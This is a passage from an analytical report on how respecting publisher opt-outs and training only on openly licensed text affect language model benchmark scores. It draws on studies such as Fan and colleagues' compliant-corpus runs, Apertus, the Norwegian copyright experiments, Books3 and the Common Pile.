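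Other evidence makes the gap more believable than the PubMedQA result alone does. In the longer run, scores rose on both medical tests, which Fan and colleagues had matched to medical text, while restoring the other two groups changed the PubMedQA score by only 0.2 points. The long cooldown also contained about ten times as much medical text as the short one, which plausibly explains why their results differed. The smaller run had little chance of showing an effect on PubMedQA because the right answer to about 55 per cent of its questions is "yes", so a model that scores 57 per cent has barely improved on giving that answer every time.

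Maths and science text raised the domain-specific test score by 1.1 points, almost half the gain from medical text. This may be noise, or it may be a real effect, because the maths and science group includes Elsevier, which publishes medical journals.

The design also lacks a useful control, a run that added the same amount of medical text from sites that allow AI crawlers. Without it, it is unclear whether the model needed the refused articles in particular or would have gained as much from any extra medical text. If any medical text would help as much, a developer could respect every opt-out and still close the gap by giving more weight to the medical text that remains.

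Fan and colleagues state in their abstract that excluding major publishers leads to declines in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Their results make a small loss of medical ability plausible, but one run per condition and a net change of eight answers on the main test are too little evidence for such a firm claim.

### Apertus at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The Apertus models show how capable models can be when a developer applies the same filter at a much larger scale. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first versions in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the models in the main comparison above. About 40 per cent of the text was in languages other than English. The models are "fully open" because the developers published the data and code as well as the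 parameters. "Open-weight" models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, come with their parameters but not their training data.

*Apertus* compares its models with others of the time, all before post-training. The last column averages seven knowledge tests, including MMLU. Several cover many languages or regional cultures, and the Apertus team wrote the one on Switzerland.

| Model | General language tests | MMLU | All knowledge tests |
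|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B (fully open) | 64.0 | 60.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 65.4 | 63.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open-weight) | 64.4 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | 67.7 | 71.9 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open-weight) | 67.3 | 75.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 69.8 | 83.3 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model performed about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, did about as well as other models on general language but scored well below them on knowledge, even below an OLMo model less than half its size. Both Apertus models were weak at mathematics and code. After post-training, the larger model averaged 54.4 on six tests of these skills, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.3.

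These differences do not isolate the effect of respecting opt-outs, because Apertus also differs from its rivals in other ways that could raise or lower its scores. It has a different architecture and covers different languages. Its developers removed the 5 per cent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages, and they used an unusual training objective that skips some tokens so that the model cannot memorise passages. Most of the rival models, unlike Apertus, had also gone through a kind of reinforcement learning known to improve mathematics and code.

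Isolating the effect of opt-outs would require a second Apertus, trained in the same way on the unfiltered corpus, and the developers did not train one. Their small-scale dataset trials came close to this comparison, but model size and filtering changed together. They first ran the trials on 1.5-billion-parameter models without the opt-out filter, then repeated most of them on 3-billion-parameter models with the filter. Apertus therefore shows that a developer can respect opt-outs retroactively and still build a useful large model, but not how much better that model would have been with the refused text.

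### What Apertus 1.5 changed

The developers released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. They trained the original models further, to a total of 19 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 17 trillion for the larger, according to the model card, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The card describes opt-outs as respected "where possible". For text, Xu and colleagues used the same filter as before. The new version also handles images, and some image collections record only the address of the company that hosts a picture, not the site that published it. The developers could not apply the filter to those images.

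Xu and colleagues tested the old and new models side by side, again before post-training. The set of tests differs from the one used in 2025, so the scores can be compared only within this table.

| Model | Factual knowledge (six tests) | Reasoning, maths and code (eight tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B (fully open) | 42.6 | 54.8 |
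| Qwen3.5 9B (open-weight) | 60.1 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 47.3 | 58.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B (fully open) | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | 67.7 | 82.8 |

The smaller model gained 19 points in reasoning, maths and code while the opt-out rule for text stayed the same, so much of its earlier weakness in these areas must have had other causes. Among other changes, the developers gave maths and code a much larger share of the text in the cooldown. The model's factual average did not rise, but it includes both a large fall on SQuAD v2, a reading test, and a 9-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

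Xu and colleagues also found a likely flaw in the original 70-billion-parameter run. Doubling its peak learning rate gave better results in trials, which suggests that the original model learned too slowly. Its training data may therefore have contained some of the knowledge it lacked in 2025.

Apertus 1.5 still trails the best open-weight models by a wide margin, and some of its users blame limits on its training data. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built on the model, as saying that the data limits that come with full openness have "consequences on performance and general capabilities". Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, thinks they can lead to a slight loss of quality. Both opinions are informed, but neither speaker had a matched model to compare, and both were talking about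 openness and copyright in general. Proprietary developers may also hold licensed archives that no public crawl contains, which Apertus would lack even if its developers ignored every robots.txt file. Money and computing power matter too. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### Whether the gap grows with size

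No study published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated the matched comparison with larger models. Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models would give the same result, and there are reasons to expect either outcome.

Larger models memorise more of their training data, and faster. A 1.5-billion-parameter model may retain little of a medical article even if it was trained on it, while a 70-billion-parameter model might retain the article and so lose some knowledge when a filter removes it. Larger models also need more text. When good text is scarce, an 8 per cent cut means repeating old documents or accepting worse ones, and the 100-billion-token runs could not show the effect of doing so.

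Longer training might also shrink the gap, because the model has more chances to learn the same facts from sites that did not opt out. Fan and colleagues note that across the Pinocchio tests as a whole, the gap was less prominent after 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion, although the medical gain became more prominent.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) offers indirect evidence from experiments on quality filters, in a setting where computing power is plentiful but data is limited. Unfiltered text hurt models at low computing budgets, but large models that trained for long enough caught up and extracted useful information even from very noisy pages. Large models can therefore probably replace some of what they miss in opted-out articles with material from worse pages. But the finding also implies that any discarded text has some value to a large model, and text from health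 publishers and newspapers is much better than those noisy pages. Because the experiments concern quality filters, they do not show which effect is stronger for opt-outs.

The computing power required helps to explain why nobody has simply run the test. Training needs computing power roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that rule, a non-compliant twin of the smaller Apertus model would need 800 times as much as one of the small 100-billion-token runs, and a twin of the larger model 7,000 times as much. The cooldown method needs far less. Another laboratory could start from one of the Apertus team's published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved partway through training. A 100-billion-token cooldown of the 8-billion-parameter model would take only about five times the computing power of one of the small runs. With several repeats,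 and a control that adds medical text from sites that allow AI crawlers, this experiment could show whether the medical gap is real at that size.

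## What copyrighted books and newspapers add

An opt-out filter removes many kinds of text at once, so a small average loss could hide a larger loss from removing one kind. Several studies have tested professionally written text separately by removing newspapers or books from a corpus or adding them. The results range from almost no effect for English newspapers to a gain of about 6 per cent for Norwegian ones.

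### A corpus without newspapers

Fan and colleagues tested what would happen if smaller news publishers opted out as the big ones had. They removed the text of the 1,158 news publishers on a public list, which made up about 4 per cent of the compliant corpus's tokens, and trained a third model on the remaining text in the same way as the compliant and non-compliant models.

This model averaged 42.6 on the ten general benchmarks, between the non-compliant model's 42.5 and the compliant model's 42.8. Scores on individual benchmarks moved by up to 2.3 points in either direction. The score on ARC-Challenge, a school-science test, rose from 32.8 to 35.1, which is probably noise, like the compliant model's jump on Winogrande.

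Few of those benchmarks have much to do with the news. Scores did not fall on the two parts of the Pinocchio collection that relate to it more closely. The temporal part draws on Wikipedia, and the "real world" part covers political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact has examined.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to republished articles, which their filter leaves in, and to other sources that carry the same facts. Their explanation is plausible, since *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in a corpus, the more likely a model is to recall it. If fifty sites report an election result and ten of them are newspapers, deleting the newspapers still leaves forty reports. Models can also recall facts after much more careful deletion. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*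 (2026), researchers deleted every sentence that contained both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, from a model's Persian training text. The model still got many of the facts right in Persian, perhaps because it picked them up from the rest of the document.

The two news-related tests favour facts of this kind. Wikipedia's editors summarise what newspapers report, and PolitiFact mostly picks claims that many people have already heard. A council vote that only one local paper covered is not repeated elsewhere in this way, and none of these benchmarks tests knowledge of it. The tests could also miss a decline in how well a model handles news writing. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), pretraining on news pages instead of a general web crawl raised the score from 68.2 to 73.7 on a reading test made from news articles.

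### Recalling the *New York Times*

To test for knowledge of particular articles, Fan and colleagues sampled 12,800 *New York Times* articles from the non-compliant corpus. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article, let it continue, and measured the longest unbroken string that the continuation shared with the original. They also compared the two texts using BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences from 0 to 100.

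They also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write two tests of 1,000 questions each. In the first, the model being tested has to choose an article's real continuation over three versions that each contain a small factual error. The second consists of factual questions about the events in the articles. Every question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Longest copied string | BLEU | Picks the real continuation | Answers questions |
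|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant, 100 billion tokens | 23.11 | 0.63 | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Compliant, 100 billion tokens | 21.27 | 0.51 | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Compliant without news, 100 billion tokens | 21.06 | 0.55 | 48.9% | 27.3% |
| Compliant, 1.7 trillion tokens | 21.65 | 0.54 | 50.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.99 | 1.95 | 63.8% | 36.4% |

The paper does not give a unit for the length of the copied string, but it is almost certainly characters, because the BLEU scores are so close to zero. If so, the non-compliant model's longest match was about four words, and the compliant model's was two characters shorter. The drop also appeared with prompts of 128 and 512 tokens, so it may well be real, but neither model had memorised the newspaper in any useful sense. Fan and colleagues suspect that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise it.

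The fall from 28.9 to 27.5 per cent amounts to 14 questions out of 1,000. The standard error is about 1.4 points for each score and about 2 points for the difference between them, so chance alone could easily produce the gap. The gap looks bigger when the scores are measured from the guessing rate, which the non-compliant model exceeded by 3.9 points and the compliant model by 2.5, but mostly because neither model knew much.

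The longer-trained compliant model scored 30.2 per cent, higher than both, although its corpus contained no pages from nytimes.com. Restoring news in its cooldown gave 30.1 per cent. More training on other text therefore helped at least as much as the newspaper's own pages. Large models can answer most of the questions without the articles. DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.0 per cent correctly when given the article and 91.7 per cent without it, though it may have trained on the same articles or learned the same facts elsewhere.

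Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained on compliant data lose specific knowledge from the newspaper. This is likely true of some articles, but a 14-question difference is weak evidence. The design may also understate the loss. The small models were trained on only about 2 per cent of the corpus, and Fan and colleagues do not say whether they sampled the articles from that part. If the articles came from the whole corpus, the non-compliant model was trained on very few of them.

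### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

The clearest gains from training on professional writing were found in Norway. In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rightsholders asked their government for compensation if developers trained on their members' work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much that work helps a model. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the country's newspapers. The rightsholders agreed to the experiment, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

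The team built two corpora. The "base" corpus has 40 billion words of web pages, government reports, code, public-domain books and some newspapers that were already available for language research. The "extended" corpus has 82 billion words, including 18 billion from copyrighted books and 9 billion from copyrighted newspapers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of steps, then tested both models on 28 Norwegian tasks grouped into nine skills. The base model's skill scores add up to 414.0 and the extended model's to 441.8, a gain of 6.7 per cent.

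The two corpora differ in more than copyright. To keep the balance of languages, the team added about 15 billion words of other text to the extended corpus, including more Wikipedia and code. The team also trained the base model on its smaller corpus three times and the extended model on its corpus twice.

In a second experiment, the team trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps, about 40 billion tokens, on one kind of text at a time. The table gives the totals and the results for some of the skills.

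| Skill | Base | Newspapers added | Non-fiction added | Fiction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian grammar, commas and idioms | 38.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
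| Variety and readability of output | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| **All nine skills** | 414.0 | 440.4 | 427.4 | 408.2 |
| **Change from base** | | +6.4% | +3.2% | −1.4% |

Adding newspapers helped most, but almost all of the gain was in language skills. Without the grammar and translation scores, the newspaper model scores about 5 points below the base model. World knowledge scores hardly changed, which agrees with the English result. The model apparently learned Norwegian punctuation from the edited newspaper prose, but few of the facts that the tests cover.

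Training on fiction lowered the model's total score on the 28 tasks, although it made the model's writing more varied. None of the tasks measures storytelling or an understanding of plot, so the score is a poor guide to how much novels help a model that people use to write stories. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing.

The experiment has no control in which the base model was trained for another 10,000 steps on its old corpus. Some of the change in every column may come from the extra training, so it is safer to compare the results for the three kinds of text with one another than with the base model's.

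The gains also shrank when the team trained the models further on about 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The extended model's lead fell from 6.7 to 2.9 per cent. The base model's score for grammar, commas and idioms rose from 38.3 to 53.5 and its translation score from 41.6 to 58.8, so the examples improved these two skills about as much as 9 billion words of newspapers did.

The lead almost vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. Mistral scored 480.3 after further training on the base corpus and 483.0 after further training on the extended corpus, a difference of 0.6 per cent. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. A model already trained on a lot of text may gain little from more text of any kind, or Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar material. Only the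 first would be good news for a developer who wants to leave copyrighted text out, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of the base models, because the base corpus included newspapers they had licensed for language technology before generative AI. The team removed those newspapers, about a billion words, and trained new models, which performed about as well.

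### Books3 and the names in particular books

Books3 is a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser packaged for training language models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether commercial models know these books better than other books. They could not train models that large with and without Books3 to compare them, so they looked for traces of the books in existing models.

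The test removes a name from a short passage, and the model has to fill it in. It uses up to 100 passages from each of 12,916 books, and each passage is 40 to 60 tokens long and contains only one name. People who haven't read the book score about zero, because the passage rarely has enough clues to work out the name.

Comparing books in Books3 with books outside it would mislead if the collection favoured well-known titles, which models would know better anyway. Jia and Nagaraj used publication dates to avoid this problem. Books3 holds many books from the 2010s and few from after 2020, so a book from 2018 is far more likely to be in it than one from 2022, regardless of merit. They estimated the effect of inclusion from how scores rose and fell with each year's share of the collection.

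| Model | Average score | Gain from Books3, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detectable |

The gain of 21 to 23 per cent amounts to two or three more correct names in every hundred passages. It was larger for books with few reviews on the site Goodreads. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that a model can learn the names in a famous novel from summaries, reviews and quotations, but must be trained on the text of an obscure one to learn its names.

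For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. There is no obvious reason why training on a book would make a model worse at recalling it, so the result hints that publication year also affects scores in some other way, perhaps because people wrote more online about books from some years than from others. The measured effect of Books3 could instead be too small, because Jia and Nagaraj took the full text of all their test books from Library Genesis, another pirate library. If a developer trained on that library, its training data would include many of the comparison books too.

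In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects to the word "performance" in the title of Jia and Nagaraj's paper. Earlier researchers designed the missing-name test to detect memorised books, and Sag argues that a high score is almost no evidence that a model can summarise, translate or follow instructions. Sag is right about general ability, and Jia and Nagaraj concede that the test is narrow. But users also want a model to know what happens in particular books, and the result is informative about that.

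Removing Books3 also worsens perplexity, a broader measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 is equivalent to choosing the next token from six equally likely options. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on helping models to handle long documents, compares versions of earlier systems trained with and without Books3. For YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can take in, removing the collection raised perplexity on old books from 6.02 to 6.59 at a length of 8,000 tokens. This means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 16.6 to 15.2 per cent.

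Han and colleagues think the cause is the quality of the writing in Books3. But results on scientific papers worsened just as much, from 2.96 to 3.30, so the length of the books may matter more than their style. A second system, CEPE, worsened less, from 6.24 to 6.40 on old books. Its figures without Books3 come from a new run of the published code, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the change.

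### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies changed different amounts of text. Fan and colleagues removed 4 per cent of a corpus and replaced it with other educational English text. In the Norwegian research, copyrighted books and newspapers made up a third of the extended corpus, and the second experiment trained the model only on these sources for 10,000 steps.

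Publishers' refusal to let developers train on their text could weaken a model much more in a small language than in English. A developer who drops English newspapers can still use trillions of other tokens, while the Norwegian base corpus was so small that developers trained the model on it three times. Publishers in a small language may therefore hold a large part of its well-edited text.

Books are also harder to replace than news because fewer copies circulate. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that about 90 per cent of the long book passages that commercial models could reproduce were missing from two huge web corpora, so the models had probably trained on the books themselves. Models retain much more of some books than of others. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted nearly all of a few famous books from one commercial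 model, but a tenth or less of the book in most of their other attempts.

Finally, the tests measure different kinds of knowledge. Exam questions and political claims draw on facts that many writers repeat, so no single publisher has much effect on the score. But the name of a minor character in a little-known novel may appear in only one document. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that publishers with unusual material should have more bargaining power when they sell licences. A developer who cares only about benchmark scores would still have little reason to pay them, because a model can lose all knowledge of such a book without any change in its average score on tests like MMLU.

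## What models trained only on openly licensed text can and cannot do

An opt-out filter leaves 4.5 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, but an open-licence filter leaves far less English text. Most openly licensed text comes from universities, governments, patent offices and programmers. Models trained only on this text do well at code and fairly well at exam questions, but poorly at questions about everyday life.

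### Thirty sources of open text

The Common Pile is the most thoroughly tested collection of this kind. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They kept only public-domain and openly licensed text, and left out text written by language models, which has an unsettled legal status.

People sometimes repost work they don't own under an open licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. They therefore kept only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. This ruled out OpenAlex (a large catalogue of research papers) and an existing collection of YouTube transcripts. To replace the transcripts, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand.

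The team found few openly licensed web pages. They searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons mark, then checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text. Only 537 had clearly licensed all their writing; on other sites, the mark might cover only a single photograph. After cleaning, the search yielded 58 gigabytes of text. Openly licensed news from twenty outlets, including Global Voices and Meduza, came to 0.3 gigabytes.

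Cleaning and deduplication reduced the collection from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes, mostly by discarding code. Patents then made up more than a third of what remained. To avoid training mainly on patents, the team trained a small model on each large source, tested it, and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. They call the result the Comma dataset. The table groups its sources by type.

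| Kind of text | Share after cleaning | Share of the Comma dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 36% | 4% |
| Research papers | 19% | 34% |
| Code | 14% | 13% |
| Public-domain books | 7% | 2% |
| Forums and chat logs | 7% | 20% |
| Law and government | 7% | 4% |
| Wikis | 4% | 10% |
| Web pages and news | 3% | 9% |
| Textbooks, video transcripts and practice tasks | 2% | 3% |

Personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport are rare in this mix. The people who write them, like the tomato-growing blogger in the opening example, seldom think about licences.

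### Strong on exams, weak on everyday tasks

Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each, using the same settings. Two of the other corpora, KL3M and Common Corpus, also aim to contain only open text. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents because its makers reject licences that require adaptations to carry the same licence, which rules out Wikipedia. Common Corpus covers many languages, so it has less English.

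The remaining three corpora include text regardless of its licence. The Pile is a 2020 mix of 22 sources, OSCAR is a lightly filtered web crawl, and FineWeb is a carefully filtered one.

| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M (open) | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Common Corpus (open) | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Comma dataset (open) | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
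| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

The last column is the mean of the seven published scores. The paper's averages are one to two points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test.

The Comma dataset beat both other open corpora on all seven tests. It matched FineWeb on ARC and MMLU, which test school science and exam subjects, but trailed it by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA. Comma includes 3 gigabytes of practice tasks, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Without them, its average score fell only to 38.5, still just ahead of the Pile.

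The sources in the mix probably explain this pattern. Research papers supply a third of the tokens, and they use the vocabulary of science exams. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how a description of an everyday activity continues, and many of its passages come from wikiHow, a how-to site whose licence forbids commercial use. PIQA tests knowledge of practical household tasks, which research papers do little to teach. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research in which blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport had the most influence on HellaSwag scores.

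*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in models trained on text from its collection of about 2 trillion tokens, which includes government records, old books and newspapers, research papers, code and a few large websites. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7 per cent on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9. But it scored only 52.6 per cent on choosing the sensible ending to a story, compared with 59.4 for Gemma and 50 for guessing. The two models differ in much more than the licensing of their training text, so this is only supporting evidence.

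### Comma against Llama

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, both called Comma and both with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The closest comparisons are the first two generations of Meta's Llama, which were about the same size and were trained on about as many tokens. HumanEval, in the table below, tests how well a model writes short programs.

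| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Nine tests without code | All eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 57.4 |
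| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

Both Comma models have a higher overall average than the matching Llama, but only because of the two code tests. On the other nine tests, each Llama leads by between 1 and 1.5 points. Programmers commonly use open licences, so a developer who keeps only openly licensed text loses little code.

Chance may account for much of Comma's lead over Llama 1 on ARC-Challenge. The one-trillion-token model scored 52.8, 8 points above Llama 1, but two further training runs with slightly different settings scored 45.2 and 47.2, and the two-trillion-token model scored 45.8. Comma's weakness on HellaSwag is consistent, with every run scoring between 60 and 65, at least 11 points below both Llamas.

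More training of the usual kind would probably not close that gap. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 times as many tokens as Llama 1 and scored less than a point higher on HellaSwag. The Comma models seem to lack the right kind of text.

These baselines are old. Meta released Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting web pages and now train models for far longer. Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, from 2025, to show how much training practice had advanced. It beats the better Comma model by 14 points on average, but it was also trained for much longer, so we can't tell how much of that lead comes from unlicensed text. The Comma results therefore show that openly licensed text was roughly as useful as the unlicensed corpora of 2023.

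### Training on the same text again and again

The cleaned Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens, at the paper's rate of four bytes per token. To reach 1 trillion, the team used most of the favoured sources six times, but only a quarter of the patents. The cooldown then added up to two more passes over small sources such as open textbooks. For the two-trillion-token model, the team ran through both stages of this schedule twice:

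```
2 × (6 passes in the main stage + 2 in the cooldown) = 16 passes
```

A model generally learns less each time it sees the same text again, so heavy repetition wastes computing power. Comma's average score still rose from 54.7 to 57.4 with the longer run, though some other settings also changed. Kandpal and colleagues think a data mix designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better.

The shortage is much worse at the scale of recent models. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take 78 passes through the whole cleaned collection, patents included. Langlais and colleagues likewise say that Common Corpus alone is large enough only for small models. By contrast, the Apertus developers respected opt-outs and still had enough text for a 15-trillion-token training run.

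The supply of openly licensed text is growing. Judging by the sources with reliable dates, about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But much of the collection is open papers and code, and adding more of these would not necessarily supply the missing everyday text.

### A longer comparison from 2026

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026), published late that year, is the most informative test of open corpora so far. It compared models trained on nine corpora with the same architecture, tokeniser and settings. The models came in four sizes, from 0.13 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, and each run used 300 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as in the small Common Pile test. The three open corpora were the Comma dataset, the English part of Common Corpus, and MixtureVitae, a newer corpus that adds many worked problems and instructions.

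The table gives the results for the largest models, in per cent. The averages in the last row come from the individual scores.

| Test | Chance | FineWeb-Edu | MixtureVitae | Comma dataset | Common Corpus (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 26 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 21 | 49 | 21 | 19 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 48 | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 77 | 72 | 63 | 61 |
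| OpenBookQA | 25 | 42 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 65 | 73 | 62 | 62 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 67 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| PIQA | 50 | 77 | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| COPA | 50 | 82 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| **All eleven** | | 57 | 56 | 50 | 47 |
| **Without MMLU and CommonsenseQA** | | 64 | 59 | 56 | 53 |

The Comma dataset scored 7 points below FineWeb-Edu, and Common Corpus scored 10 points below it. Both scored below all six corpora compiled without regard to licences at all four model sizes. At the largest size, the best of those six, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ, averaged 64.

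The Comma dataset also trailed FineWeb-Edu on the ARC science exams, by 12 points on the harder questions and 14 on the easier ones, although it had matched FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, which cover the subjects where open text is strongest. Research papers apparently prepare a model for school science about as well as general web pages do, but less well than pages that explain things to learners.

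The 7-point gap is much larger than anything Fan and colleagues found when they removed opted-out sites. But it does not isolate the effect of licences, because the two corpora also differ in how their makers selected and weighted the text. Nezhurina and colleagues also chose their settings using C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which may have favoured those corpora. They trained each model only once, so the 1-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and MixtureVitae could be luck, but a 7-point gap across eleven tests is unlikely to be.

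### Why MixtureVitae comes so close

MixtureVitae's high average, which seems to show that open text can match the unlicensed web, comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests, it scores 59 to FineWeb-Edu's 64 and leads the Comma dataset by only 3 points. *open-sci-ref-0.02* points out this weakness, and six of its authors also helped to build MixtureVitae, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success.

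The FineWeb-Edu model scored about as well as guessing on both tests. Nezhurina and colleagues think these scores depend heavily on whether the corpus contains instructions and reasoning problems. A model that wasn't trained on multiple-choice questions may have learned a fact and still fail to pick the right option. MixtureVitae's high scores may therefore reflect exposure to the format as well as knowledge.

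MixtureVitae's rank depends on which tests are included. It comes fourth of nine datasets on all eleven tests, but falls to seventh, behind the Pile, without CommonsenseQA and rises to third without HellaSwag. Removing any single test leaves the Comma dataset and Common Corpus in the last two places.

MixtureVitae's rank also depended on model size, rising from eighth at 0.13 billion parameters to seventh at 0.4 billion, fifth at 1.3 billion and fourth at 1.7 billion. A developer who had tested only the smallest model would have rejected the corpus. One plausible reason is that very small models cannot learn much from worked problems, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't show whether the corpus would keep rising in the ranking at 7 billion or 70 billion parameters.

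The *MixtureVitae* corpus (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) contains 211 billion tokens, so a training run of 300 billion tokens repeats some of them. Wikipedia is the largest single source, and the rest includes papers, code, company filings, web pages, maths problems and instructions. Much of the problem and instruction text was generated by language models. The team used only models with permissive licences, but the people whose writing trained those models may not have consented to that use.

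The corpus also includes text that does not strictly meet the open-licence rule. By the team's count, about 200 billion tokens do meet it. The rest includes government websites without an explicit licence, whose inclusion the team justifies partly as fair use. The team found some other web pages by searching for licence phrases and excluding pages with terms such as "all rights reserved", but the checks for the Common Pile showed that a licence phrase on a page does not always cover its text.

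The problems and instructions make a large difference in mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. After 300 billion tokens, the MixtureVitae model solved 53 per cent and the Comma model 6 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu model solved 3 per cent after a trillion tokens. On short programming exercises, the three models scored 38, 22 and 0 per cent respectively.

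To find the cause, the team trained new models on 100 billion tokens with parts of the corpus removed. Removing the instructions and maths cut the GSM8K score from 47 to 3 per cent, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41. The corpus includes GSM8K's official practice questions, so the model trained on it had seen problems of the same type as those in the test. The team also looked for leaked test questions, and the scores stayed high after the overlaps were removed.

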